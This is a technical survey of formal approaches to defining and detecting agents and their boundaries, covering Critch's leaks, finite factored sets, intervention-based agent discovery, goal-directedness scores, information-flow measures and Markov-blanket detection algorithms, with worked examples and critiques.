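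A *finite factored set* is a finite set of possible outcomes together with one way of factoring it. An outcome can be a complete world history rather than a momentary state. The *sources* of a feature of the outcome are the smallest set of factors that determines it. The usual term is "history", which I avoid because it could be confused with a world history. Two features are *orthogonal* if they have no sources in common. One feature comes *before* another if the second has all of the first's sources and at least one more.

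This sometimes lets us infer from probabilities which variable came first. Suppose V is 1 with probability 0.2, the switch E is independently on with probability 0.1, and V′ = V XOR E. Someone who receives many pairs of values of V and V′, without knowing which came first, can define a bit M that is 1 when the two differ. V is independent of M, but V′ is not, because V′ is 1 with probability 0.8 when M is 1 and 0.2 when M is 0.

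If the independence of V and M reflects orthogonality, V must come before V′:

1. V′ and M together determine V, so every source of V is a source of V′ or M.
2. V shares no sources with M, so all of V's sources are sources of V′.
3. By the same argument with V and M exchanged, all of M's sources are also sources of V′.
4. M varies, so it has at least one source, which V′ has and V lacks.

The inference depends on that opening assumption. Garrabrant proves that two features are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent under *every* distribution that makes the factors independent. Independence under one φ may be a coincidence. For example, if V and E are fair coin tosses, V′ is also independent of M, and the same argument would put V′ before V. No factored set can represent those independences, so the theory does not cover the original four-bit world. For this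 reason, Garrabrant lists the uniform distribution on four outcomes as an obstacle.

The theory also can't recover facts that don't show up in any outcome. If P equals E in every possible outcome, they are the same feature, so we can't use independence to tell whether V reads P or E.

Its main advantage for boundaries is that it treats derived variables like any others. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, a later version of the theory, show why causal graphs have trouble representing such variables. Let X be a list of numbers, Y their average, and Z equal to Y plus independent noise. Once we know X, learning Z adds no information about Y, because X determines Y. Once we know Y, learning X adds no information about Z. In a causal graph, these two independences would imply that Z is unrelated to both X and Y, which is false. So no graph containing all three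 variables matches their independences exactly. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that causal abstraction uses separate models for its two levels because one graph can't represent both.

Finite factored sets also clarify when setting a derived variable makes sense. In the original four-bit world, suppose V and E are both 0, so V is also 0 at the next two steps. If V were instead 1 at the next step, its value one step later would depend on how we made the change. If we started V at 1, it would stay at 1, but if we turned the switch on, it would return to 0. Garrabrant calls a feature *counterfactable* if it determines all its sources, which removes this ambiguity. It is often enough that, once we know the feature, learning its sources gives no further information about whatever we care about. For example, if a gas affects a cell only through its temperature, it doesn't matter which arrangement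 of molecules produces that temperature.

These ideas explain why Garrabrant prefers features of the world to physical nodes. In the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he also objected to Critch's model of time, in which the same parts persist through a single sequence of steps. In his view, time and boundaries are both mostly about one thing screening off another, so a theory of boundaries especially needs to get time right. In a factored set, order in time depends on which features share sources, and two features may have no order.

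However, finite factored sets can't yet replace Critch's diagram because they lack a direction of information flow. A factored set with two factors resembles Garrabrant's earlier models of an agent and its environment, except that it doesn't specify which factor is the agent. Garrabrant hopes to extend the theory to continuous time, but its main results cover only finite sets, and it isn't clear how to define a feature's sources for infinite ones. Infiltration would also need a new definition, because there is no V′ to compare with the present E without a shared sequence of steps.

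## Defining agents by how they respond to interventions

Critch's leaks describe what happens in a world's histories, and so far interventions have only helped check what the leaks mean. Interventions can also define what an agent is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently.

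For example, a firm sets its price to maximize profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it, the firm would choose a different price. By contrast, a rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. As long as the pipe stays the same, the rock stops the water as well as any plug a plumber could choose, so it looks as if it had the goal of stopping the water. But if someone widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size and water flows past it, whereas a plumber would have chosen a bigger plug.

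Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how much of the process that created it we include. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

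Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the learned policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes after training. Similarly, if a bacterium's genes fix how it swims, evolution and the bacterium together might pass the test even if the bacterium alone fails.

### Mechanism variables

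Kenton and colleagues use two types of variable to express what a system would do in a different world. An *object-level variable* describes something that happens, such as which way a mouse goes. A *mechanism variable* describes how an object-level variable depends on its direct causes. Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable. The mechanism variable for a decision is the decision rule, and the one for a physical outcome is the outcome's probabilities given its causes.

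A *mechanised causal graph* shows both types of variable and can include arrows between mechanisms. Causal models usually exclude such arrows by assuming that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Agents violate this assumption because their decision rules respond to other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods based on this assumption are suitable only for data from processes without agents.

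The two types of variable correspond to two types of intervention. Suppose a mouse faces the same choice many times and learns only from earlier rounds. To intervene on a mechanism, an experimenter changes it in every round, so the mouse can learn about the change. To intervene on an object-level variable, the experimenter changes it in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse cannot adapt.

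### From experiments to decisions and goals

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There are three object-level variables:

- D is the mouse's choice to go left or right.
- X is the square where it ends up. The floor is icy, so X matches D with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side.
- U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

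*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for a wider audience, names the three mechanisms policy, iciness and cheese distribution.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. In general, the probability is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) higher for right than for left, so the best choice changes whenever p or q, but not both, crosses ½.

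Algorithm 1 finds the arrows. The experimenter picks two variables, holds all the others fixed by intervention, varies one of the two and checks whether the other responds. Three object-level variables and three mechanisms give 30 possible arrows to test. The experiments reveal the ordinary arrows D → X and X → U, and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable.

They also reveal two arrows between mechanisms. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned this goes left, so the policy responds to the cheese distribution. If p instead falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse usually slips and again does better by choosing left, so the policy also responds to iciness.

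The algorithm then looks for *terminal* arrows, which identify what an agent values for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. V's mechanism still responds after the experimenter stops W from affecting anything downstream.
2. V's mechanism no longer responds after the experimenter stops V from affecting anything downstream.

The arrow from cheese distribution to policy passes both tests. It passes the first because U has no effects to remove, so the test changes nothing. It passes the second because the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese if the experimenter places it in a random square regardless of what it chooses. The arrow from iciness to policy fails the first test, because iciness doesn't matter to the mouse if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

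The second test also handles the case where someone widens the pipe by heating it and the heat makes the rock expand too. The rock's size then responds to the change in the pipe. But the rock would expand just as much if its size had no effect on the water, so the arrow isn't terminal.

Algorithm 2 turns the result into a *game graph*, which labels each object-level variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. In the example, D is a decision, X is a chance variable and U is a utility. If terminal arrows link several decisions and utilities, the algorithm assigns them all to one agent.

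Algorithm 3 converts a game graph back into a mechanised causal graph. It gives every variable a mechanism, then draws an arrow from a variable's mechanism to a policy if changing that mechanism could change the best choice. To check this, it adds an extra cause to the variable and uses the graph to determine whether that cause could still provide information about the agent's utility once the decision and its inputs are known. In the mouse example, an extra cause of X affects U through X, and an extra cause of U affects U directly, so the algorithm restores both arrows to the policy. The arrow from the cheese distribution is terminal because the path from D to U does not pass through another of the mouse's utilities.

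Algorithms 2 and 3 reverse each other only under certain conditions, because a game graph does not record every dependence between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends content to maximize the clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. The game graph contains no path from the user's later opinions to the system's utility, which suggests that the system has no incentive to change them. But if engineers fitted the predictions to past clicks, the predictions depend on how people react to recommendations. The system's policy then adapts to its own influence on users, a dependence that appears only in the mechanised graph.

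Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 recover the correct game graph under five assumptions, including that agents always choose a best policy and don't switch between equally good policies for no reason. The algorithms can fail when these assumptions don't hold. For example, Algorithm 2 labels an agent's decision as chance if the agent can affect its own utility only because another agent adapts to its policy.

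In a comment on zac_kenton's Alignment Forum announcement, co-author Tom Everitt wrote that he saw conceptual clarification as the work's main value, and that it hardly mattered whether practical algorithms existed.

### The range of interventions

This definition avoids one of the main problems with trajectory distributions. While p stays at 0.75 and q at 0.9, the mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that always goes right out of habit produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so φ can't distinguish them. Lowering q to 0.1 distinguishes them, much as an intervention distinguished a system that reads its sensor from one that reads the environment directly.

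The definition also excludes the frozen bit that leaked nothing under Critch's definition, because the bit would stay the same however its effects on the world changed.

However, the result now depends on which interventions the experimenter tries. The table shows what the two mice do once they have learned, with p fixed at 0.75.

| Values of q tried | Mouse that seeks cheese | Mouse with a habit |
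|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | right |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | right | right |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | left at 0.1, right at 0.9 | right |

An experimenter who tries only values from 0.6 to 0.9 concludes that neither mouse is an agent. The range of interventions therefore has the same role that support had for φ, since responses to interventions outside it go undetected. One of Kenton and colleagues' five assumptions, the counterpart of full support, requires that interventions can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way. For a bacterium, this would mean being able to make its movement depend on its flagella in any such way.

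Unlike φ, the range of interventions has no probabilities attached. A single response is enough to establish an arrow, however rarely the relevant conditions occur in nature. Two observers who agree on the variables and the interventions therefore get the same game graph, even if they disagree about how likely each condition is. This removes one source of disagreement in Dalcy's Lenia example, where the frequency of bullets affected the verdict on a glider, although the observers must still agree on which bullets to fire.

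### Variables and mechanisms

The list of variables matters as well. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. Algorithm 2 gives different labels depending on which variables the model includes:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
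| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues consider each label reasonable in context. If the chosen variables leave out the blueprint, the thermometer itself shows that someone made a decision. They conclude that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on a frame, here the choice of variables. This supports Abel and colleagues' claim that agency is frame-dependent. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the abstract, states that the method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

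MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the method also needs someone to decide which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and Everitt co-wrote both papers. In the 2024 paper's version of the mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves. We can treat the cheese's position as an ordinary variable, or treat the same causal structure as containing mechanisms. Algorithms 1 and 2 find an agent only when we include mechanisms.

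In *discovering agents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader finds a similar ambiguity in the recommender example. The model of the user seems to be a mechanism, but Kenton and colleagues draw it as an object-level variable because other object-level variables depend on it.

The distinction is especially hard to draw in Critch's setting, where the world state contains everything and the transition rule never changes. What a mouse has learned is part of its viscera and the ice is part of its environment, so both are ordinary parts of the state that change slowly or not at all.

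Kenton and colleagues show how to turn such a description into one with mechanisms. They consider a program that repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward after each choice. Its policy in the second round depends on the first reward, which depends on the mechanism that produces rewards. If we leave out the first choice and reward, and merge each mechanism across the two rounds, we get an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. Whether something counts as a mechanism therefore depends partly on the timescale we choose.

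### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues avoid mechanism variables and replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The prediction of a system's behavior from a goal is based on a set of policies, one for each level of success the system could achieve. Each is the most random policy that achieves its level, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The prediction then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behavior.

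Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse sees the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time. A blind guess about the mouse's direction leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The best prediction based on the goal leaves about 0.72 bits, and the score is the difference, about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0.

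The score handles different degrees of competence well, but it can't exclude the rock. Suppose the rock could have any of eight sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. If the rock has that size, the goal of blocking the pipe predicts its size perfectly, and the score is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the maximum. The score depends on what the system actually does, so a lucky fit counts as much as a deliberate choice.

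MacDermott and colleagues say the main drawback of their score is that it describes behavior only under a particular distribution. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if they differ in their first action and therefore spend their time in different places. The researchers suggest that calculating the score under interventions might solve this problem, but leave that to future work.

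The choice of variables also matters. If the goal can be any function of a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always define a goal of doing exactly what the system does.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) returns to mechanism variables but defines agency relative to a utility function and a *rationality relation*. This relation specifies which responses to the other mechanisms count as rational, for example only those that maximize expected utility. A mechanism variable is an agent, relative to a given utility function and rationality relation, if its responses are always rational.

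According to the paper, any mechanism variable can be an agent if we allow every utility function. Even the rock qualifies, because any response maximizes a utility function that assigns the same value to every outcome. To exclude the rock, we would have to require a particular goal, such as stopping the water, and then check whether the rock's size changes with the pipe.

### Interventional measures of information flow

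Other researchers use interventions to measure how strongly one variable affects another, without looking for goals. Ay and Polani's information flow, which the previous section compared with transfer entropy, replaces the observed probabilities in conditional mutual information with the results of setting variables. To apply it to Critch's infiltration, write s for the system's present state (v, a, p) and y for its next state (v′, a′):

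flow = Σ P(s) P(e | do(s)) P(y | do(s, e)) log₂ [P(y | do(s, e)) / m(y | s)]

The sum runs over s, e and y, and m(y | s) is the average of P(y | do(s, e)) over e, weighted by P(e | do(s)).

The formula still contains two distributions, which *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) separates. We randomize E for each s using P(e | do(s)), which interventions determine, and then average the results using P(s), which still comes from φ.

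The flow also depends on which variables we hold fixed. Lizier and Prokopenko explain that to measure a direct effect, we must fix either all the other sources or enough of them to block every indirect path. According to *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, we can't expect the flow to follow a chain rule, which would let us divide the total influence of several variables into successive contributions.

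Janzing and colleagues object that the flow can depend on how two causes came to match. In the four-bit world where V′ = V XOR E and the sensor P always equals E, E makes V flip in the same way whether P copied E or E copied P. But the flow from E is 1 bit if P copied E, as in the previous section, and 0 if E copied P, because setting P then also determines E and leaves nothing to vary.

They propose to measure an arrow's strength by cutting it, as if it were a wire. We disconnect E from the system and feed in a random value with the same overall frequencies as E, but independent of everything else. The strength is the KL divergence between the original distribution and the one after the cut:

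strength = average of log₂ [P(y | s, e) / Σ P(e*) P(y | s, e*)]

The sum is over e*, the possible values we could feed in, and the average is over φ. Janzing and colleagues compare this to an experiment on a vaccine that older people request more often but that protects them less. To cut the arrow from vaccination to infection, we keep the number of vaccinated people the same but choose them at random, regardless of their age and wishes.

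When V reads E, with E a fair coin toss, the measures give the following results in bits:

| How P and E came to match | Infiltration | Ay and Polani's flow | Strength of the cut arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| P copied E | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E copied P | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If V reads P instead, all three measures are 0 in both cases. Janzing and colleagues also prove that the strength equals the conditional mutual information plus a term that is never negative. Infiltration therefore never exceeds the strength of the arrow from E to the system, and the two are equal when E is independent of V, A and P.

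Cutting the arrow reveals an influence that a matching sensor would hide, but the strength, like infiltration, depends on how often E takes each value. For example, if the switch is always on, the value we feed in always equals the original, so the strength is 0.

When there are several arrows to cut, we also have to choose a joint distribution for the values we feed in. Suppose the environment contains two fair bits that always match, and V′ is their XOR, so it is always 0. If we cut both arrows and feed in two matching bits, V′ is still always 0 and the strength is 0. If the two bits are independent, V′ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the strength is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues choose independent bits because someone who cuts one arrow can see only the frequencies of the values sent along that arrow.

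### Agents and bodies

Kenton and colleagues do not try to determine where an agent's body ends. Their mouse example has variables for the mouse's choice, its position and the cheese, but none for its skin or brain. If a person who wanted a toy mouse to reach the cheese steered it with a joystick, the mechanised graph and game graph would be the same, even though the decisions would come from outside the toy. Critch's definition, by contrast, cannot measure a leak without a variable for the inside.

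The number of agents also need not match the number of bodies. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a learning program consists of a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The algorithms find two agents because the actor's goal is a high prediction and the critic's goal is an accurate one. A coarser model of the same program contains a single agent.

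In another example, a human and a robot share a utility, and Algorithm 2 assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a mistake and hope to correct it by considering what each decision-maker can remember.

We could combine the two approaches to test whether a system's decisions preserve its boundary, as Critch requires. After identifying V, A, P and E, we could treat the boundary's survival as a possible utility and change which actions protect it. For example, if a bacterium normally survives by swimming away from a toxin, we could make swimming toward it the safe choice and see whether the bacterium, or its descendants after many generations, changed direction.

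## Finding boundaries in recorded data

A program that searches for boundaries estimates probabilities from how often each combination of values occurs in a finite record of some variables. It uses these estimates in place of φ, which it cannot access, so the boundaries it can find depend on which variables the researchers record, for how long, and under which conditions.

### Errors from finite samples

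A short record can make infiltration look too high. Suppose a system sets V′ by tossing its own fair coin at every step, so the true infiltration is 0, and the environment is so detailed that it never repeats a state during the recording. Each environment state then identifies a single time step, and therefore a single value of V′. Within the record, the environment predicts V′ perfectly, so the estimated infiltration is about 1 bit.

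For smaller environments the error shrinks as the record grows. If E has no influence and every combination of values occurs, a standard approximation for the average excess is

excess ≈ (number of next system states − 1) × (number of environment states − 1) × (number of present system states) / (2n ln 2) bits

Here n is the number of recorded steps. If V, A and P are one bit each and E has 10 bits, a million steps give an excess of about 0.018 bits. If E has 20 bits, the same accuracy takes about a billion steps.

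We can avoid the time-stamp effect by using the link between infiltration and prediction. We train one predictor of V′ and A′ with access to E and another without, then compare them on a part of the record that we didn't use for training. The environment states there are new, so memorizing the training states doesn't help.

The opposite problem is that a record may contain no breach even though breaches can happen, and testing on new data doesn't solve this. If a switch turns on with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of the other steps, a record of 100 steps contains no breach with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and the estimated infiltration is then 0. With 500 steps, this probability falls to about 0.007. If the switch never changes within a history, as in the original four-bit world, we need records of many separate runs.

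The starting state can affect an estimate as much as the length of the recording. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) estimated the mutual information between a cell's present and next values in automata of 10 cells, using 200 steps from each starting state. For some rules, the estimate varied widely with the starting state. For example, suppose each cell in a ring copies its left-hand neighbor. If the ring starts with alternating 0s and 1s, a cell's present value determines its next one, and the estimate is 1 bit. Starting with five 0s followed by five 1s gives about 0.28 bits, and starting with ten 0s gives 0.

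Pooling steps also gives wrong results if the world changes during the recording. Suppose V and E are independent coin tosses at every step, each landing on 1 with probability 0.1 in the first half of the record and 0.9 in the second. Infiltration is 0 in each half, but the pooled record gives 0.091 bits, because E helps reveal which half a step came from. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) addresses this type of problem by using Markov blankets to sort a record into periods with different causal structures. The method worked on synthetic data and on data from monitoring IT systems, though only with linear relations and two or three types of period. It had trouble with steps near a change.

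### Learning Critch's factorization

Dalcy had first proposed searching for Critch's boundaries directly. One neural network would map each world state to V, A, P and E, and another would reconstruct the world state from them. A penalty for reconstruction errors would keep this mapping close to one-to-one. Training would then adjust the mapping to reduce estimated infiltration and exfiltration. Once the mapping was fixed, a third network would learn the system's decision rule.

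Dalcy suggested comparing two cellular automaton worlds, one containing only random debris and the other a glider that survives noise. If the method worked, the leaks should be lower in the world with the glider. Dalcy also considered scrambling the grid with a fixed one-to-one map, so that the networks could not rely on neighboring cells affecting each other.

Dalcy reported no results and withdrew the proposal because different choices of φ would lead to different conclusions about the same glider. Dalcy now considers intervention-based methods like those of Kenton and colleagues a better starting point.

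The proposal has other problems that a better φ would not solve. The networks could reduce both leaks to zero by putting the whole world into P. Fixing the size of each part would prevent that, but the networks could still assign frozen variables to the viscera, or construct a variable like U, which hid a switch by canceling its effects. The comparison could also fail if the debris has settled into patterns that no longer change. The next world state then always equals the present one, so every factorization has zero leaks and no glider could score lower.

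Estimating the leaks inside the training loop also creates a risk that training will hide a leak instead of removing it. Some common estimates of mutual information are lower bounds that depend on how well a network can detect the dependence, so training could lower the estimate by making the leak harder to detect.

### Unsupervised Agent Discovery

In December 2025, Gunnar Zarncke, founder of the AI alignment nonprofit aintelope, published a working program meant to find agents in unlabeled data without a list of candidates. The method is called Unsupervised Agent Discovery, and his Foresight Institute profile lists it as a 2026 project.

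Zarncke tested it on simulated data. Several agents, each a simple state machine that acts as a controller, share a simplified environment, and the simulation records all their variables. The program then takes five steps:

1. It discards variables that show too little activity.
2. It groups the rest into N clusters according to their mutual information.
3. It tests whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, with a tolerance of ε bits.
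4. If the tests fail, it lowers N and returns to step 2.
5. It sorts each cluster's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states, and counts everything else as environment.

The blanket condition comes from earlier work on Friston blankets. In Critch's letters, it requires V′ and E′ to be independent given the system's present state, so the amount that must stay below ε is I(V′; E′ | V, A, P). Infiltration instead uses the environment's *present* state. The two can disagree completely, as these worlds show when we estimate both quantities, in bits, from many runs:

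| World | Zarncke's condition | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| fixed switch makes V flip | 1 | 1 |
| switch with a new random setting at every step makes V flip | 0 | 1 |
| shared fresh coin sets V′ and E′ | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row the switch controls V completely, but by the next step it has a new setting that is unrelated to V′.

The first of Zarncke's three findings from the simulations is that agents quickly merge into one when they share resources or otherwise interact. He attributes this to the blanket condition, since interacting agents are not causally independent. But Critch's definition allows agents to interact without any leak, provided the influence passes through outputs and inputs. Suppose a new coin toss sets the state of Alice's viscera at every step. Her output copies the toss one step later, Bob's input copies her output, and Bob's viscera copy his input. Alice and Bob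 then both have zero leaks and also pass Zarncke's condition.

Clustering by mutual information could still merge Alice and Bob. From one step to the next, Alice's viscera share 1 bit with her output, her output shares 1 bit with Bob's input, and his input shares 1 bit with his viscera. Only the link from output to input crosses between agents, but it is as strong as the other two, so link strength doesn't show where the boundary is. Mutual information within a single step doesn't help either, because all four variables are independent there.

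The condition itself can also cause the program to merge separate agents. If a random event gives a piece of food to either Alice or Bob, and their viscera register the result in the same step, Alice's next state reveals Bob's. As with the shared coin in the table's last row, the condition fails by 1 bit even though neither agent affects the other. When a test fails, the program allows fewer clusters, and a single cluster containing everything passes automatically because no environment remains. A longer recording would not fix either cause of merging.

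The second finding is that the program is likely to misclassify variables that rarely change unless it has many samples. Zarncke altered his state machines to avoid rare changes, and he suggests that a practical version should flag such variables. The misclassification happens mainly because a variable that doesn't change during the recording has no measurable relation to anything. But even with unlimited data, a test that tolerates 0.1 bits of infiltration would accept the boundary when a switch takes over V in 1 step out of 100, because the infiltration is only 0.081 bits.

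The third finding is that agents count as one if they behave identically. Zarncke's example is solar panels that are far apart but respond to sunlight in exactly the same way. The program puts them in one cluster, and the cluster passes the blanket test. He found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense.

The cause here is the sampled distribution, combined with a definition that accepts more than one answer. Suppose each panel has a sensor that copies the sunlight and an internal state that copies the sensor. Each panel alone has zero leaks, and so does the pair, so the definition accepts either boundary. Clustering selects the pair because the panels always match, and a longer recording would not change this. If each sensor instead makes independent errors 10% of the time, and sunlight is a fair coin toss at every step, the two sensors share only 0.32 bits, while each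 sensor still shares 1 bit with its own panel's next internal state. Clustering could then separate the panels. An experimenter could also separate them by shading one panel. Zarncke regards interventions as a promising direction but left them out.

The method does not yet find agents in real-world data. Zarncke warns that an unrecorded common cause could lead to mistaken boundaries, that a change during the recording could interfere with the search, and that the number of combinations to check grows rapidly with the number of variables.

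### Dynamic Markov blanket detection

Zarncke's clusters contain the same variables throughout a recording, so they can't follow an agent that moves. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that labels each small element of a world, such as a particle, as part of an object's inside, its boundary or its environment. An element's label can change over time.

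Behind the labels are three groups of hidden variables, which summarize the environment (s), the boundary (b) and the inside (z). For a single object, the model works as follows:

- *Hidden variables.* The next values of s, b and z are linear functions of the present ones plus noise. The model contains no direct influence between s and z.
- *Labels.* Each element's label changes at random with learned probabilities. It can't switch directly from inside to environment or back, so an element has to pass through the boundary.
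- *Observations.* Each element's measured values depend only on the group of hidden variables that its label selects.

The algorithm alternates between estimating the hidden variables from the labels and the labels from the hidden variables, updating the model's parameters as it goes. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least 10 times on each data set and report the run with the best score on a measure that rises with closeness of fit and falls with complexity.

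In a world where each cell interacts only with its neighbors, every cell has a blanket at every moment, and allowing blankets to move adds many more. To choose among them, Beck and Ramstead select the division that gives the simplest description of the whole world. They claim only that the resulting labels help with prediction and compression, not that the labeled objects have a special metaphysical status.

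The model assumes that the inside and the environment do not influence each other directly, so the algorithm has to treat any such influence in the data as noise or choose different labels. The algorithm always returns some boundary. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026), which reuses the algorithm, notes that it finds whichever blanket the data most strongly support, without guidance about what that blanket should mean.

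Beck and Ramstead also state that the lack of direct influence between inside and outside makes their histories independent given the boundary's history. As shown earlier, this can fail if both sides influence the same boundary variable, which their linear model allows. The algorithm therefore tests for missing arrows, which doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket.

They tried it on four simulated systems:

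- *Newton's cradle*, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum along. A method with fixed blankets picked out the middle ball however many balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labeled the moving balls as the object and the resting ones as the environment, with balls briefly becoming boundary as they collided. Its second most common answer made the resting balls the boundary between a moving ball on one side and a moving ball on the other.
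- *A burning fuse*, recorded as fuel, oxidizer and temperature at 200 locations in 200 runs. The object was the flame, its boundary was the front and back of the burning zone, and it disappeared when the flame went out. Some runs of the algorithm instead labeled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these had worse scores.
- *The Lorenz attractor*, a single point that moves chaotically between two loops. The algorithm labeled the point as object near one loop, environment near the other, and boundary in between.
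- *Particle Lenia*, a version of Lenia made of particles. Starting from a disordered soup, the particles formed a structure like a cell. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and found five, which were a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus.

The burning fuse is the best evidence that this approach can follow something that moves and replaces its matter. The hidden variable for the inside tracked the heat released, while the one for the environment tracked the flame's position. This agrees with the earlier six-bit example, in which an agent's position caused leaks when it was treated as part of the viscera but not when it was treated as part of the environment.

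In the other results, the label "object" implies little. The cradle can reasonably be divided in two ways given the same data. The Lorenz system contains only one point, so its "object" and "environment" are the same thing at different times. In Particle Lenia, the membrane counts as a new object after it develops, and an account of a growing organism would have to avoid this. Beck and Ramstead judge the labels mainly by whether they look sensible to people.

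The paper acknowledges that the algorithm isn't reliable for prediction. The linear model treats nonlinear effects as noise. Boundary variables were meant to influence how labels change, but the tested version omits this influence, so without new data the labels soon become uniformly random.

### Related tests with interventions

Nobody appears to have calculated Critch's infiltration and exfiltration from recorded data. Work with similar names often has a different aim. For example, *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference* (Muppidi, 2025) studies how to identify and model intentional agents from raw perceptual data.

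The closest recent experiment starts from a given boundary. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) simulated rings of 210 cells, in which 10 neighboring cells followed one rule and the other 200 followed another. They flipped single cells on either side of the boundary and measured how much of the other side changed over the next 32 steps. They did this for 2,000 pairs of rules, with 16 random starts each.

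When the results were weighted by how long a disturbance persisted inside the 10 cells, 725 pairs had more outward than inward influence, 900 had more inward influence, and 375 had a score of zero. For one pair of rules, widening the inner region from 6 cells to 20 reversed the dominant direction from inward to outward. Widening the region also made more cells follow the inner rule, so the reversal followed a change in the world's dynamics as well as in the boundary.

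LuValle and colleagues don't divide the boundary into inputs and outputs, so they measure all influence that crosses it, including influence that Critch would consider legitimate rather than a leak.

They also constructed two controllers that should match their action to a random challenge. Both transmit the same amount of information from sensor to memory to action, but one does the opposite of what the task requires. With some noise, the correct controller succeeds 78.8% of the time and the inverted one 21.2%. A search based only on Critch's leaks would also miss this difference. To test his condition that a system's decisions preserve its boundary, we also have to measure whether the boundary survives.

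### What experiments can establish about a definition

Simulations are useful because the experimenter knows where the agents are. We can calculate the leaks for the correct division before the search, then compare them with the leaks for the division the program finds. If the correct division has lower leaks, the search failed. If it has higher leaks under an accurately estimated φ, minimizing leaks is the wrong criterion for that φ. If the two tie, as with one solar panel and two, the definition needs another criterion to choose between them. Without this comparison, we couldn't tell whether a wrong answer came from the sample, the search or the definition.

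A successful search is weaker evidence, because it covers only the worlds and conditions that the experimenter tried. Doubrovinski (2026) proves in *Individuality from information and intervention* that some differences never appear in a recording. In his example, each cell contains two bits. Under one rule, nothing changes. Under the other, the first bits stay in place and the second bits move one cell to the right at every step. If both worlds start in the same state, with every second bit at 0, neither ever changes and their records are identical.

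Suppose the first bits contain two copies of the same pattern, some distance apart. Under the first rule, a disturbance to the left copy never reaches the right one. Under the second, changes to the left copy's second bits eventually reach the right copy. Any method that uses only the record must return the same result for both worlds. A longer recording wouldn't help distinguish them, but one that started with some second bits set to 1 would.

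Doubrovinski also shows that knowing which interventions have an effect is not enough to identify a world's rule. In another pair of worlds, each cell contains several bits. One rule moves the contents of every cell to the right unchanged, and the other reduces them to a single bit as it moves them. He chooses a starting pattern that this reduction leaves intact, so the records are again identical, and the same interventions have an effect in the same places. To distinguish the two rules, an experimenter has to measure how much of each disturbance arrives.
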